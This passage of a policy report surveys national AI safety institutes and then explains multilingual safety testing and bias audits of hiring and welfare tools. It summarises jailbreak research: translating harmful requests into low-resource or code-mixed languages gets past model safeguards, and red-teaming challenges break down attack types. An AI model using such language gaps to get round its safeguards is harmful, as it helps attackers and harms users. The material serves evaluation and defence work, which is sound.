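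The two governments chose similar risks but gave different reasons. Kyle presented the British change as a way to protect citizens and build public confidence in AI. Lutnick, quoted by CIO Dive, complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that they would no longer hold innovators back. Carvao (2025) of Harvard's Kennedy School argued in an opinion piece that the new name showed a shift away from long-term risk reduction and public accountability and towards speed and competitiveness. The remit only partly supports this, because it covers weapons and cyberattacks, which are among the most serious long-term risks.

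The centre's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, shows how much the stated purpose of a remit can affect what is tested. Testers examined the models' security and how often they repeated false or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government. Public and community programmes often study political falsehoods, but this security body did so because the falsehoods served a foreign state. Its remit did not call for the same test on an American model that repeated an American politician's claims.

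Since then the centre's main difficulty has been instability. In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Without such a law, the administration can reorganise the centre as it likes. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

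By November the centre had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff were informally answering to an office of the White House, which worried people who wanted the centre's judgements to be independent. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also based on AP reporting, the centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It may still be doing useful tests for the government, but other countries can't learn from unpublished results, and outsiders can't check whether politics affected them.

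### India's hub and its partners

India announced its institute in January 2025 and chose to spread the work across universities and other partner institutions, coordinated by a small hub in the government's IndiaAI programme. This suits a country with many technical universities, where each can work on a problem it already knows. It also makes the institute as a whole harder to hold responsible, since no single laboratory does all the work.

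The government had already begun funding projects through the safety part of the programme, and by late 2025 it had chosen 13 in two rounds. The National Institute of Technology in Raipur received money to reduce bias in healthcare systems. A project at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Roorkee generates artificial data to correct bias in training sets. Digital Futures Lab, a research group, and Karya, a company that pays rural workers to produce data, are testing agricultural language models for gender bias. A model trained mostly on text about male farmers might recommend a loan or machine that a woman without land in her own name can't get. CivicDataLab is building a toolkit that would let affected people take part in an audit.

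Three of the projects deal with deepfakes. IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras are working on a general detection system, and IIT Kharagpur is working on one that would spot a cloned voice during a call. IIT Mandi is working with a state government's forensic service on detecting fake video, fake audio and forged signatures. A forensic service is a sensible partner because police and courts are among the first to need such a tool. Other projects are closer to frontier-model safety work, including a red-teaming tool for language models and research on making a model forget part of its training.

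These grants pay for building tools, which protect people only once a hospital, bank or police force uses them. The sums are also small. In 2024 the government planned to spend about 205 million rupees ($2.4 million) on the safety part of IndiaAI, or 0.2 per cent of the programme's budget. Most of the rest was for computing power, start-ups and training. India has far less money for AI safety than Britain, but it spends a good part of it on the subject that Britain left out.

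### Singapore's existing centre

Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre its AI safety institute in May 2024. The centre had opened at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with a grant of S$50 million ($37 million). CFG lists the centre's subjects as testing, the safe design and use of models, and "content assurance", which means finding out whether and how AI produced a piece of content. Content assurance is directly relevant to deepfakes. CFG also notes that the centre has a wider scope than the British institute and has to balance safety against encouraging innovation.

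The centre works alongside the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency that regulates and promotes the digital industry, and the AI Verify Foundation, which the agency set up to develop testing tools. In 2025 the agency and the foundation ran a trial in which 17 organisations that used generative AI, including banks and health services, worked with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers examined finished products, such as a tool that summarises medical records, rather than only the models inside them. They found that they often had to look at the steps within a product, because the final answer alone did not show where a mistake had started.

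This is closer to an audit than most institutes get, but it depended on volunteers, and an organisation that suspects its hiring software discriminates has little reason to offer it for a public trial. Singapore has also led work on testing models in Asian languages, including a red-teaming challenge with participants from nine countries. It works on frontier risks too. In 2025 it brought together scientists from several countries, including the United States and China, to agree on research priorities for AI safety.

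### Australia's three goals and its promised law

Australia signed the Seoul agreement on institutes in May 2024 but did not announce its own until November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding. Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department. Its website says its goals are to test new models and applications, to help regulators respond to risks and harms, and to shape AI development and international rules in Australia's interests.

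The first goal covers frontier models, including AI agents, and the institute has signed memoranda of understanding with frontier companies. The second goal makes the institute's work much broader than its British counterpart's. The institute monitors how AI affects families, communities and businesses, and its technical advice is meant to help the agencies that enforce existing laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and discrimination. If an Australian job applicant complained about a biased screening tool, the institute could explain to the discrimination regulator how the tool worked, and the regulator would then use its own powers. A separate body, the National AI Centre, uses the institute's findings to advise businesses and the public.

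The design is sensible, but much of it is still a plan. The institute "will gain" insights into real effects and "will provide" technical information to regulators. The reports it lists come from joint exercises with other countries. With this budget, it may struggle to follow both the newest models and the whole economy.

The government has also promised a law on AI safety standards, which it intends to introduce to parliament in early 2027, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). Companies would have to allow independent evaluations of their models and maintain security controls at every stage of development. The evaluation requirement would provide the guaranteed access that the British committee wants. Much depends on details still to come, such as who may carry out an evaluation, what happens after a bad result, and whether a foreign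 developer could avoid the law by not selling in Australia. Because the promised duties concern model developers, they would do little for the job applicant, who would still depend on the older laws.

### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments had announced in Seoul, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul agreement but were not founding members. India, which had not yet announced its institute, was not a founding member either.

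Membership is open to different kinds of body. Japan's institute works with many ministries and mostly writes guidance that companies can use for their own tests. Its guide to evaluation covers fairness, privacy and misinformation as well as security. Canada had set aside C$50 million over five years and funds much of its research through grants to academics. South Korea's institute sits in a public research laboratory and has a basis in the country's AI law, which took effect in January 2026. That legal basis would make it harder for a minister to rename or dissolve the institute. Kenya joined without founding an institute. The EU's AI Office was the only member that could enforce a law on AI developers.

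The network is a forum and has no authority over its members or over companies. Members use it to compare methods and run joint tests, which have covered different languages and the risks of AI agents, such as data leaks and fraud. At the first meeting, the members made research on AI-generated content a priority, and several promised to fund it.

In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety", as the British and American names already did, and emphasises measurement. This probably makes cooperation easier for governments that disagree about what safety includes, since they can agree on how to run a test without agreeing on which harms matter most. But someone still has to choose the tests, and members with more staff and better access to models will usually have more to propose.

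### Which way the institutes are moving

| | Britain | United States | India | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | November 2023 (announced) | January 2025 (announced) | 2022; safety institute since May 2024 | November 2025 (announced) |
| Parent body | Cabinet Office | NIST, in the Commerce Department | IndiaAI, under the technology ministry | Nanyang Technological University, with government funding | Industry department |
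| Budget | £60 million a year to 2029/30, plus £120 million | $10 million in 2024/25 | About $2.4 million for the wider safety programme | S$50 million set-up grant | A$29.9 million |
| Power over companies | None | None of its own | None | None | None; law promised for early 2027 |
| Harms named | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, loss of control | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign influence | Bias, deepfakes, privacy, weak security | Unsafe models and products, AI-generated content | Risks from frontier models; harm to families, communities and businesses |
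| Published output | Test results, technical reports, testing software | Evaluations of models, until it stopped publishing | Funded projects at partner institutions | Joint tests, research priorities | Reports from joint tests |

The two oldest institutes, in Britain and the United States, have changed their names and remits to focus more on frontier risks. Britain's has gone furthest, and its recent work on loss of control goes beyond the crime and security threats that the government emphasised in 2025. The American centre took on a similar list of risks, but since it stopped publishing, it has been hard to tell how much it works on any of them.

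The other three countries started with a broader scope that still includes frontier risks. India and Singapore put bias, deepfakes or finished products near the centre of their programmes, while also doing some research on advanced models. Australia wants to cover both everyday harms and frontier risks, and its promised law focuses more on the latter. Most of the five countries' institutes therefore still deal with everyday harms, but most of the money goes to institutes that do not, because Britain plans to spend more on its institute in a single year than India, Singapore and Australia have together announced for theirs.

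These are mostly stated aims, and an institute can name a harm without spending much time on it. Institutes can get money and access more easily for work on frontier models. A government worried about a cyberattack can find £120 million quickly, and an AI company can hand over a model in an afternoon. To study discrimination, an institute would need records from thousands of employers and public offices, and none of the five has the power to demand them.

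## Testing models in local languages and cultures

An institute that can't demand an employer's records can still test how a chatbot behaves in Khmer or Swahili. It needs access to the model, computers to run it, and people who know the language and the country. A small institute may well have better access to such people than a large AI company. These tests matter because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply in another language, or it may repeat a local insult that its makers wouldn't recognise.

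### Why safety in English may not carry over

Developers make a chatbot safer mainly by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by adding filters, separate programs that check incoming and outgoing messages. The model and the filters both learn from examples, most of which are in English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, reports that safety training is rarely done in other languages, and then only in a handful with plenty of digital text. Most safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000 or so languages. Low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing AI models, may have almost no safety examples.

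In 2023, researchers got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 79 per cent of the time by translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages. The rate for high-resource languages was below 15 per cent, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field. GPT-4 is now an old model, but researchers are still working out why this happened. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares models' internal patterns when they process harmful requests. Literal translations and culturally adapted versions produced similar patterns within a language, but these patterns were only weakly related to those associated with safety in English. A model might therefore understand a request well enough to answer it without treating it as the kind of request it learned to refuse. This explanation is plausible but unproven,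 because the evidence is correlational.

Many people also mix languages within a sentence, or write Hindi in Latin letters. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) summarise their group's experiments on this in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*. Harmful requests succeeded about 9 per cent of the time in English and about 69 per cent when the researchers rephrased them in mixed language. The models seemed to give less weight to the words that signalled danger. The same weakness appeared with messages that ordinary users had written, so triggering it doesn't require a skilled attacker.

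Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that moderation filters judge a message largely by its vocabulary and too little by what it does. A filter may block a group's friendly use of a word that outsiders use as a slur, and miss a polite message in which an adult asks a child to keep a secret. They tested how well five openly available systems, from a simple word list to two current multilingual filters, could tell hateful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems did better than the simpler ones in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.

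Testers sometimes need to know a society as well as its language, because some harms make sense only to people who do. Western tests for age bias usually focus on prejudice against older people, but Vietnamese experts in a Singaporean exercise were more concerned about prejudice against the young. Local law can also affect how dangerous an answer is. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an answer about biological materials may be fairly harmless in a country that controls access to them and dangerous in one that doesn't.

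### How a multilingual safety test works

Suppose Cambodia's health ministry wants to know whether a medical chatbot is as safe in Khmer as in English. The testers first work with local doctors, midwives and patients to decide which harms to test for. These might include a dangerous home remedy that no American benchmark covers.

Next they write the prompts, preferably in the informal Khmer that patients use. Translating an English benchmark is cheaper but brings in foreign names, laws and assumptions. In one international test, Canadian staff found that a prompt about copying a poem by T. S. Eliot no longer tested anything, because the copyright had expired in Canada. However, a prompt about a Cambodian remedy may have no English equivalent, so it can't be used to compare the two languages. The ministry therefore needs a set of matched prompts in both languages for the comparison, and a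 set of local prompts to find harms that the matched set leaves out.

The testers then collect the chatbot's answers, ideally several times, since the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and a dangerous dose in another. Khmer-speaking clinicians or another AI model ("LLM-as-a-judge") grade the answers, with a separate category for nonsense. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests of open-ended answers can confuse poor grammar with unsafe behaviour when a model barely knows the language. A model that fails to understand a harmful request may also look as if it refused.

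The testers can now calculate two figures:

- The *unsafe-response rate* is the number of unsafe answers divided by the number of answers graded.
- The *language gap* is the unsafe-response rate in one language minus the rate in English, in percentage points.

Say the ministry uses 400 matched prompts in each language, and careful human graders find 12 unsafe answers in English and 36 in Khmer. The rates are 3 per cent and 9 per cent, so the gap is 6 points. If the prompts are a fair sample and the answers are independent, the usual 95 per cent margin of error for a gap is

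1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. Here it comes to about 3.3 points, so the true gap probably lies between 2.7 and 9.3 points. With only 100 prompts per language and the same rates, the margin would be about 6.5 points, and the ministry couldn't rule out that the chatbot was equally safe in both.

This calculation assumes that the graders are right, but an AI model that the ministry uses to save money might grade English perfectly and misread some Khmer.

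| Khmer grader | Truly unsafe answers | Grader's mistakes | Reported rate | Reported gap from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 36 of 400 | None | 9% | 6 points |
| Too lenient | 36 of 400 | Passes 24 unsafe answers | 3% | None |
| Too strict | 12 of 400 | Fails 24 safe answers | 9% | 6 points |

Although both graders agree with a perfect human grader on 94 per cent of the Khmer answers, the lenient one hides a real gap and the strict one shows a gap that doesn't exist. Adding more prompts would only shrink the margin of error around the wrong figure. The ministry would have to ask Khmer speakers to regrade a sample of the answers, including ones the grading model had passed, and count wrong passes and wrong fails separately.

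Sabadin and colleagues warn that when testers compare many languages, the measured gap between the best and worst looks too large, because results vary by chance even when a system serves every language equally well. If eleven languages all had a true unsafe-response rate of 5 per cent, and testers used 100 prompts in each, the best and worst results would typically be about 7 percentage points apart.

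### The international network's joint tests

The international network of AI safety institutes has tried these methods jointly. In a first trial in November 2024, members ran three existing benchmarks of mathematics, reading and general knowledge on Meta's Llama 3.1, according to Korea AISI, South Korea's institute. The trial mainly showed that the institutes needed to agree on their methods.

A safety test followed in February 2025, according to AISI's account of the series. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The other participants together translated more than 6,000 prompts and checked the answers in languages their staff knew. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and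 jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). A third model graded the answers, and human graders made the final decisions.

On average, the human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English, but stayed within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of it. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The Korean team counted 127 cases in which an attack worked in Korean or English but not both. Of these, 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English, a difference much too large to be chance. English wasn't always the safest language, however. On privacy, one model scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best other language, and the second model scored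 14 points lower.

Some of the scores can be misleading. One model answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42 per cent of the time, so its Cantonese score is weak evidence of how safe it is in Cantonese. In the Farsi tests, only the English answer was acceptable in 21 of 496 cases, but the testers hadn't translated the jailbreaking prompts, where the gaps were largest.

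The most useful results concern the AI grader, which disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of Mandarin ones. Most often, the grader accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though it went on to give harmful help. Such mistakes would hide a gap in safety, but the grader could also be too strict. It accepted an English story about an armed man with a Western name but rejected the same story in Farsi with an Afghan name. The human graders were inconsistent too. Korea's four reviewers sometimes disagreed sharply, and one person could give the same answer different grades on different days.

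The institutes did not share control equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls Kenya's part in the test "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis, but Singapore built the tools and led the exercise, and Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures. The label is harsh, because members discussed the harms together and the paper calls the methods rigorous. But a country that supplies only graders can't choose which systems to test, such as the chatbot its own clinics use.

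Kenya had a somewhat larger role in the next test, for which it wrote ten fraud tasks. The network published that test in July 2025 (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). It covered AI agents in nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). The agents had simulated tools for jobs such as sending messages or moving money, and the testers checked whether the agents would commit fraud or leak private information.

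One model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent. These low rates don't reflect unsafe behaviour alone, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly. The models did slightly better in English overall, but not consistently across models and risks. With 156 tasks per model in each language, and pass rates near 40 per cent, the margin of error on a gap between two languages would be about 11 points, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The AI graders did even worse with agents than with chatbots, disagreeing with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

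The models in these tests are now well behind the frontier, so the scores are weak evidence about the chatbots people use in late 2026. The lessons about method are still more useful than the scores. In July 2026 the network issued a best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

The joint tests relied mostly on existing English benchmarks. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tried starting from local knowledge instead, running a red-teaming challenge on cultural stereotypes with a non-profit partner and institutes from nine Asian countries.

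IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) explains the method. Before the event, experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology shared examples of bias from their countries and voted on which kinds mattered most. Those from India ranked caste first, and those from South Korea put physical appearance in their top three. In November, 54 experts met in Singapore to test four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. They first agreed on what a harmful stereotype looked like in their own culture, then wrote prompts as ordinary users would, without hacking tricks. Trained graders decided whether each answer the experts reported was biased.

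The experts reported 2,209 answers, and the graders accepted 1,335 of them. In 86 per cent of the accepted cases, a single prompt was enough to produce the answer. Questions that invited flattering generalisations about a group worked especially well, perhaps because they don't sound hostile. Another 308 people took part online in December and added 1,887 accepted cases.

Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4 per cent of the successful cases from the Singapore event, and English prompts produced 30.6 per cent. These shares can't be converted into failure rates, because IMDA doesn't say how many attempts people made in each language. If the experts wrote more prompts in their own languages, or wrote better ones, the regional share would be high even for a model that was equally biased in both. IMDA says that the participants' language skills affected the result.

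IMDA held another challenge in January 2026, which produced better figures for comparing languages. More than 80 people from 14 countries, including ten of ASEAN's eleven members, tried to extract protected information from the same seven simulated applications in English and in a regional language. The applications ran on Google's Gemma 3 and a newer SEA-LION model. IMDA (2026) divides the attacks into four types and gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

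| What the attack exploited | Success in English | Average success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to recognise a hidden intention | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Sensitivity to how text is written | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Social rank, politeness or cultural setting | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| A misleading context for the request | 46.3% | 47.3% |

Applications did much worse in regional languages than in English on one type of attack, somewhat worse on another and about the same on a third. Cultural attacks worked less often in regional languages than in English. IMDA concludes that applications in regional languages were more vulnerable to most attacks, which is true of the averages but makes the pattern sound more uniform than it was. The same people attacked both the English and regional-language versions, so practice on one may have helped with the other, and their prompts were not always direct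 translations. Vietnamese participants also found that a method that worked in Vietnamese did not work as well in Malay, so a good result in one regional language is weak evidence about neighbouring languages.

### How large the gap is now

Newer studies still find gaps, but most are smaller than the 79 per cent success rate of 2023 would suggest. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test in which Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests, or 9.3 per cent. The rates ranged from 6.7 per cent in Tagalog to 10.7 per cent in Swahili and Bengali.

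The combined result is fairly good evidence of a gap in this model. The figures for single languages are much weaker evidence. Tagalog's 6.7 per cent, for example, represents only five answers. A machine translated the requests, another AI model graded the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. The fall from 79 to 9.3 per cent also cannot show how much safety training has improved, because the two studies tested different models with different requests.

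Other measures make the problem look larger. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers in total. Safety verdicts agreed across languages for only 12.8 per cent of prompts. This shows that the models were very inconsistent, but not how often their responses were unsafe, because the disagreements include cases where models refused harmless questions in low-resource scripts as well as cases where they let harmful content through. Both are real problems, but being unable to get an answer about contraception in Odia is different from getting a dangerous answer.

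Testers should measure both how often a filter blocks harmless messages and how often it misses harmful ones. Sabadin and colleagues found that if testers count only the harmless messages blocked, the language the filter handles worst can look the most fairly treated. A filter that can't interpret a language at all may block nothing in it, including the harmful messages.

### Remedies and whether they work

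Local benchmarks are the most common remedy. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) provides a set of safety tests in Albanian, and *IndicSafe* does the same for its 12 languages. For AfriHate, an earlier project, native speakers who knew the local culture labelled hate speech in 15 African languages. Benchmarks like these can reveal failures that a translated test would miss, but they don't fix the model. Their scores can also become less reliable once the tests are public, because developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores will then rise whether or not the model has become safer. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping some tests private and replacing them regularly.

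Researchers have also tried changes to existing models that require little computing power. Banerjee and colleagues report that they improved safety in all ten languages they tested by adjusting only the parts of a model most responsible for harmful answers in each language, about 3 per cent of its parameters. The models kept their general abilities. For mixed-language requests, the group redirected the model's attention to the words that signal danger, which recovered about 80 per cent of the lost safety. If that applied to the averages given earlier, attacks would succeed about 21 per cent of the time instead of 69, still more than twice the English rate.

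In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues asked people from several cultures which answers they preferred and trained models on their choices. The models gave far fewer culturally harmful answers, and often answered ordinary questions better too. The results are promising, especially for countries that can't afford to train their own model. But the researchers are summarising their own work, mostly laboratory tests of open-weight models, and nobody has yet shown that the changes protect people who use a finished product. Outside groups also can't change a closed model this way, because only the developer has the parameters.

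Fixing a model in English and hoping the fix will spread to other languages is less reliable. The same group corrected facts in models and checked the results in eight languages, and found that corrections made in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. If a developer corrected a chatbot's advice on a drug dose in English, a patient asking in Tamil might still get the old answer.

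Making filters stricter in every language is no better, because a filter that can't tell abuse from ordinary speech will block more of both, as Sabadin and colleagues point out. It needs better examples from people who speak the language, which take time and money to collect. IMDA recommends training and testing each language separately, repeating every test, and checking an application's answers before users see them. This advice is sensible, but IMDA's challenge measured the failures and did not test these remedies.

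In the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, companies accepted at least part of the responsibility for this testing by recognising the need for evaluations in under-represented languages and cultures. Since no company can test thousands of languages thoroughly, the Frontier Model Forum suggests full tests for some, basic tests for others and a minimum standard of safety for the rest. It wants jailbreak tests to cover more languages, because an attacker can pick whichever language has the weakest safeguards, even if few of the product's users speak it.

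Tests of whether models help with weapons or serious cyberattacks are still mostly in English. To write one in Khmer, a developer would need someone fluent in Khmer who is also an expert in a subject such as dangerous pathogens. The prompts can contain sensitive information, so the developer couldn't send them to an ordinary translation service, and export-control law might limit which foreign experts could see them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that national institutes could find suitable experts and give them a secure place to work.

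## Measuring discrimination in systems already in use

To check a tool that ranks job applicants or picks out benefit claims for investigation, an auditor needs the records that most AI safety institutes can't demand. Some governments now require audits of such tools, and a few cities have tested their own. (Community groups also run audits, often without any official records.)

### From finding the records to ordering a change

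An auditor first has to know that a tool exists. The Dutch Algorithm Register, an official public list, has an entry for a welfare model that Amsterdam tried out in 2023. New York City also publishes a yearly list, but City & State (2026) reports that the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, noted that the city relies on its agencies to report their own tools. An agency that doesn't think of its software as AI may leave it off the list.

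The auditor then needs a record for each person showing the tool's score, the final decision and the person's sex, ethnicity or other group. Regulators can sometimes demand these records and journalists can request them under freedom-of-information law, but an auditor hired by the employer usually gets only what the employer hands over. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted access as a common obstacle, along with disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor and which fairness measure to use.

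An audit's findings also depend on whether it covers only the tool or the whole hiring process. If a tool passes equal shares of men and women to a manager who then rejects most of the women, an audit of the tool alone would find nothing wrong. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York City's hiring law does not specify which the audit should cover.

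The calculation is often simple. In the invented town council example, the screening tool wrongly flagged 940 of 20,000 housing-benefit claimants. Suppose 2,000 claimants are seasonal workers, and they account for 500 of the 940. The tool then flagged about 25 per cent of honest seasonal workers, but only about 2.5 per cent of other honest claimants. Seasonal work may not be a ground for a discrimination claim, but nationality usually is, so the auditor would also want to know how many of the 500 are migrants.

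A gap this large still needs an explanation, which here was the tool's skewed training data. The council could retrain the tool, raise the score at which it flags people, or switch it off. If the council refused, a court or an equality regulator might be able to order a change, but the auditor could not. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, settled its first case about algorithmic hiring bias in 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system automatically rejected all older applicants, so statistics were hardly needed to show the bias. Once the EU's delayed rules for high-risk uses apply, suppliers there will have to look for bias before they sell a tool.

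### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

In hiring, nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so an auditor can rarely count a tool's mistakes. American auditors usually compare how often each group gets a favourable outcome. The *impact ratio* is one group's rate divided by that of the most favoured group. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The rule comes from federal guidelines, but *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EEOC calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

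Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women. The rates are 30 per cent and 18 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 18/30, or 0.6. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, an auditor can calculate

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the rate for everyone together, here 24 per cent. The result is about 2.8. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would occur only about once in 200 times. Statisticians commonly treat any z above 1.96 as clear evidence of a difference.

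| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 36 of 200 | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,700 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 4.7 |

The small employer in the second row also falls below 0.8, but the evidence against it is negligible because selecting one more woman would have raised its ratio to 1. The large employer in the third row satisfies the four-fifths rule, but its gap amounts to 300 women and is almost certainly not due to chance. An auditor who reports only the ratio could accuse the small employer unfairly and miss a real problem at the large one.

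Many hiring tools give candidates a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, New York City's auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), a paper by staff of the auditing company Holistic AI, argues that this can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores how scores are spread above and below the median. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the top 20 scores all belong to men, an employer that interviews only the 20 highest scorers will interview no women.

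The four-fifths rule may also carry less weight with federal agencies than it used to. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued against enforcement based on unequal outcomes, on the ground that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on workplace discrimination. Private lawsuits continue, including one over whether companies that sell hiring software can be liable for discrimination.

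### Why fairness measures conflict

Auditors can count a tool's mistakes when investigators can check the people it flags, but they must then choose among several measures of fairness. The best-known dispute over this choice is about COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups.

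Both findings can be true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when the groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose flags are equally reliable for both groups can't also have equal error rates. The proof uses four quantities:

- The *base rate* (p) is the share of a group who are true cases, such as people who reoffend.
- The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are true cases.
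- The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of true cases that the tool misses.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people who are not true cases but whom the tool flags anyway.

In a group of N people, there are pN true cases and the tool catches pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who are not true cases gives

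FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups, but the groups' base rates are 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases caught | 300 | 120 |
| True cases missed | 200 | 80 |
| People wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 80 of 800, or 10% |

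An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. The tool's designers could cut the share of innocent people flagged in group A to 10 per cent without making its flags less reliable, but the tool would then miss 85 per cent of that group's true cases, according to the formula. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

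Chouldechova applied this to 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Because these rates differed, flags that were equally reliable for both groups could not avoid some imbalance in their errors, but that does not make the imbalance acceptable. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and people still have to decide which kind of error does more harm.

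The base rates may be misleading. Official records include only the offences that the authorities discover, so if police patrol one district more heavily, its residents will have more recorded offences for the same behaviour. A tool used to direct patrols could then send police back to the same district, and an audit that used arrests to measure crime would find the tool's predictions accurate.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

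New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Wright and colleagues describe it as the world's first law requiring bias audits of commercial algorithms. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has been audited within the past year and they have given the required notices. An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, and fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

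The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, though other discrimination laws still apply. Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers them, because it applies only if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit.

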